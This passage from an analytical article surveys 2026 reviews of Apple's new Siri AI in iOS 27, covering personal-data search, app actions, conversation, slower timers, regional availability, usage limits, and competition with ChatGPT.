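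Testers had similar results in June. In *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, Wirth (2026) asked Siri what the Japanese homework was, and Siri answered by translating a conversation with the tutor. It also reported when Wirth had sold a device online and for how much. A reviewer for Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote using his own data, and Siri did as well as it had for Apple in nearly all of them. This is a useful check because a company can rehearse its own demonstration until it works.

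MacStories columnist Federico Viticci had a much worse experience with the July preview, writing that personal context had "literally never worked" for him. Siri could find recent text messages but had trouble finding older ones. When he asked when the team had taken time off the previous summer, it found only a general mention of a colleague recharging. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product for longer tasks, answered the same question with a full breakdown of the weeks in one minute.

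ChatGPT must have had access to his email or some other record of the dates. This weakens the argument that only Apple can combine a chatbot with personal data, at least for people willing to connect their accounts to another company's product.

Apple seems to have improved the search before the release. In October, podfeet's request reached back fifteen months. Viticci, who had found failures in July, listed Siri's knowledge of its owner in his September review as one of the advantages no other company can match. That doesn't prove Apple fixed those failures, because personal data varies so much between people. The search could work for someone with a tidy inbox but still fail for someone with dozens of apps and many years of messages, which was Viticci's worry.

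### Acting inside apps

Reviewers found Siri less dependable when it had to do something in an app. At release it accepted freely worded requests only for certain kinds of app, such as calendars, reminders and messages, according to MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*. For each kind, Apple had written a schema, a template of the actions such an app can perform. Developers of other apps could offer shortcuts, but users had to say a set phrase that included the app's name, much as they had with the old Siri.

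Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* compares Siri's performance over an unusually long period. Nick Heer used the first preview of iOS 27 to repeat a set of requests he had tried on Siri in 2018. The old Siri had always had trouble with "near my office" when he asked for a romantic Italian restaurant. The new Siri answered that request flawlessly, though the request called only for information, not an action in an app.

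In July, Viticci asked Siri for the notes in a folder and got an empty list. Siri also told him that it couldn't get songs from a playlist, and that a note had no links when it did have some. He then asked it to find his latest screenshot and run a shortcut he had made to put a picture of a device around it. Siri picked the wrong screenshot and couldn't carry out the two steps in sequence. But after the developer of the note-taking app Drafts added early support for Siri AI, Viticci could create a note in the app within seconds. Some of the failures therefore depended on how much work Apple and other developers had done on each app.

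Apple began to loosen these limits about two months after the release. In the test version of iOS 27.3, Siri can use any action that a developer has marked as a tool, up to 40 per app. Developers can also write skills, which are instructions for longer jobs that chain up to 32 actions. Apps with these additions can reach customers in spring 2027. MacStories called the change "a major reversal" for a midyear update. The change addresses the complaint that Snell drew from Pogue's tests, and it improves Siri's integration rather than its conversation.

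### Questions and conversations

Testers mostly found Siri good enough for ordinary questions, and some preferred it because it was easier to open. In the summer, the blogger at bzamayo wrote in *The New Siri AI* that it could replace his everyday use of other chatbots. For trivia, he went to Siri first because calling it up was "way more convenient" than opening the ChatGPT app or searching the web.

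Siri was not always consistent. When Viticci typed a request for the latest single by the singer Phoebe Bridgers, the July preview offered a record from two years earlier, but it gave the right answer when he asked aloud.

Wirth found conversation with the June preview "no different from Gemini or Claude" and thought personal context set Siri apart. If so, the chat itself gave people little they couldn't already get from a free app, and Siri differed in what it knew and how quickly people could reach it. Pogue's log is also evidence for this.

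A reviewer for 9to5Mac, who guessed that his interest in AI was about average for an iPhone user, had wanted three things from Siri before iOS 27: knowledge of the world, a conversational interface, and consistency across Apple's devices. Any good chatbot would have provided the first two. He was pleased that he could ask follow-up questions and return to old chats in the Siri app. Apple's 2025 arguments against chatbots fit that app less well than any other part of the product.

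Conversation also makes integration work better. For Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, a reviewer compared the old and new versions on everyday tasks for a couple of weeks in July. The reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm and then asked which other alarms were set for around that time. Siri named the ones at 7:33 and 7:36. When the reviewer told it to turn those on too, it did so without needing the times again. The reviewer attributed the improvement mostly to Siri finally following what people say to it.

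Siri's performance in the alarm test is hard to attribute to either ability alone. People seem to value Siri mainly for what it can do with their phone, but it can do more because it understands loosely worded requests and remembers the previous request.

### Slower timers

Two people who like the new Siri, and one who doesn't, report that it has become worse at the simple commands it was built for in 2011. In *Siri is broken*, the programmer davep (2026) calls it "a huge step backwards". He mostly uses Siri on his watch, to set timers and reminders, and the old version responded almost instantly. Ten days after the release, the new one usually failed, sometimes with a message that his main device wasn't available. When it worked, it took close to 20 seconds.

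In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) thinks much better of Siri AI overall but complains that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. On long walks, podfeet found that voice commands had become "very hit or miss" with iOS 27.

These are three people's experiences, and a fault in davep's watch or its connection to his phone could explain the worst of them. The old Siri matched a command to a preset list, which is quick. The new one could be slower if it passes even simple commands through a language model or sends them from the watch to the phone first, but none of the three accounts establishes the cause. Other commands improved, and Viticci could set several timers with one sentence.

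The upgrade may have made Siri worse for people who only wanted it to set timers. John Giannandrea reportedly believed that people wanted an assistant mainly to control their devices, and these complaints suggest that at least some of Siri's regular users do.

### Work that other chatbots do better

Testers who gave Siri harder tasks tended to go back to a competitor. Velasco (2026) used the June preview on an iPhone 17 Pro for the Tom's Guide article *I spent a week with Siri AI*. He praised its grasp of context and its integration with the system, but found it "simply nowhere near as robust, versatile, or capable as Google Gemini". Bhutani (2026) was more positive about the same early software in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* and thought it was "off to a solid start". In July, Smith (2026) described Siri as practical but plain in Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*.

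The gap is widest for the long jobs people give to agents. MacSparky's *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (2026) calls Siri solid but says Claude, connected to a set of other tools, can "run circles around" it. The writer considers that a high bar and is glad Siri is "part of the AI conversation at all".

Viticci spent his first weeks with the preview trying to replace Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with Siri, and decided that this had been the wrong approach. By September he was calling Siri AI "a breath of fresh air", but he still could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. Pogue says it replaces most of his exchanges with ChatGPT or Claude. Their different kinds of work may explain the disagreement. A day like Pogue's, full of flight times and hotel numbers, contains almost nothing that needs a more capable model, whereas Viticci writes software and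 runs a publication with the help of agents.

Most iPhone owners probably live more like Pogue did in Austin. But these reviewers write about technology for a living or as a serious hobby, and several write mainly about Apple. They know which requests to try and are willing to try again. Viticci warned against assuming that ordinary people won't notice the difference between Siri and ChatGPT.

### Who can use Siri AI

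Many iPhone owners still have the old Siri. The standard iPhone 15 and older models can't run the new one. Even on a suitable phone, installing iOS 27 isn't enough. Barlow also had to find Siri in the settings and join a waitlist, and Apple approved him within days.

Siri AI worked only in English at first. Apple added languages in October, but in November a MacStories writer in Italy reported that it still did not support Italian. He could use it in English because he had an American Apple account and had set the region on his devices to the United States.

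Apple has also been adding Siri AI to its home devices. On November 13 it was due to start selling a new Apple TV 4K and the HomeView, a $299 smart display that people control largely through Siri AI. Siri AI also works on the two previous generations of the Apple TV 4K. A new HomePod mini speaker is due to get it in some countries through a later update.

China and the European Union are two large gaps in this coverage. Apple does not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, where it is in dispute with the European Commission over the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to open some functions of their systems to competitors. Apple also does not sell the HomeView in the EU, because Siri AI is missing there.

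The features reviewers like about Siri are its main advantages over ChatGPT and Gemini: the side button, the view of the screen, and the access to messages and apps. If the law required Apple to give its competitors the same access, Siri would have to compete on the quality of its answers, which are its weaker side. Apple therefore has a commercial interest in the outcome, whatever the merits of its position on privacy or security.

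### Requests and daily limits

On its earnings call of November 2, 2026, Apple said Siri receives over 2.5 billion requests a day. This figure is poor evidence of how people have taken to Siri AI. If it covers Siri as a whole, as the wording suggests, it includes requests to the old Siri on every device that can't run the new one or hasn't installed it. A request for a three-minute timer would also count the same as a question about a potluck. A failed request can even raise the total, because people like davep ask again.

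A better measure would be the number of requests per person on the same phones before and after they got Siri AI, with timers and alarms counted separately, which Apple could easily calculate. The share of people who open the Siri app more than once a week would be more useful for measuring conversation, since they can do almost everything else without the app.

Conversational requests cost Apple more than simple ones such as setting a timer, because harder requests need a larger model on a server. MacStories quotes a support document in which Apple says that Siri AI is free but has "a generous daily usage limit". From iOS 27.3, people can raise the limit with some of the paid iCloud+ storage plans. Anyone who reaches the limit can still make everyday requests, such as texting a friend the address of a party, but advanced requests have to wait until it resets. Apple's example of an advanced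 request is texting the address and also working out when the friend must leave home to arrive on time.

Apple will therefore give everyone unlimited use of roughly what the old Siri could do, and ration the features that need a powerful model. MacStories was not surprised, since other AI companies do the same, but found it a little funny that Apple would ration models the site considers far behind the best.

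These limits complicate Greg Joswiak's claim in June that Apple has no reason to keep people talking. While a conversation is free to the user, each additional turn on a server costs Apple money, so the company has a financial reason to keep answers short as well as the principle he gave. Once heavy users can pay for more, long conversations help sell iCloud+ plans. That incentive is still much weaker than that of a company that sells ads, because most people will probably never reach a limit that Apple describes as generous.

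### Whether iPhone owners use ChatGPT less

Some people say they now use Siri in place of other chatbots. Pogue says it has replaced most of his chatbot use, and bzamayo says he uses it instead for everyday questions. *Siri Surprises and Delights … Most of the Time* (podfeet, 2026) describes paying $20 a month each for Perplexity and Claude, and using Perplexity instead of Google for about six months. Siri AI became a habit on podfeet's iPhone and MacBook Air so quickly that the podcaster noticed it mainly when using another Mac that didn't have it yet. People who already pay for chatbots should be among the hardest to win over, but podfeet was using Siri for quick questions and had kept Claude for programming and difficult technical questions.

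These anecdotes fit the prediction in MacStories that Siri AI threatens ChatGPT mostly among its free users, but they can't show how many such people there are. The user totals that OpenAI and Google published this autumn don't help much either, because they cover every kind of device, and OpenAI gave its figure only fifteen days after iOS 27 came out.

Apple's uneven release offers a good way to test whether the new Siri has reduced ChatGPT use. The iPhone 15 and the iPhone 15 Pro went on sale together, but only the Pro can run Siri AI. If Pro owners have used ChatGPT less since September and owners of the standard model haven't, Siri is the likely reason. Comparing Britain with Ireland would provide a similar test, because both have English-speaking iPhone owners but those in Ireland are in the EU and can't get Siri AI. OpenAI and Google can see which phones and countries their users connect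 from, so they could already know the answer.
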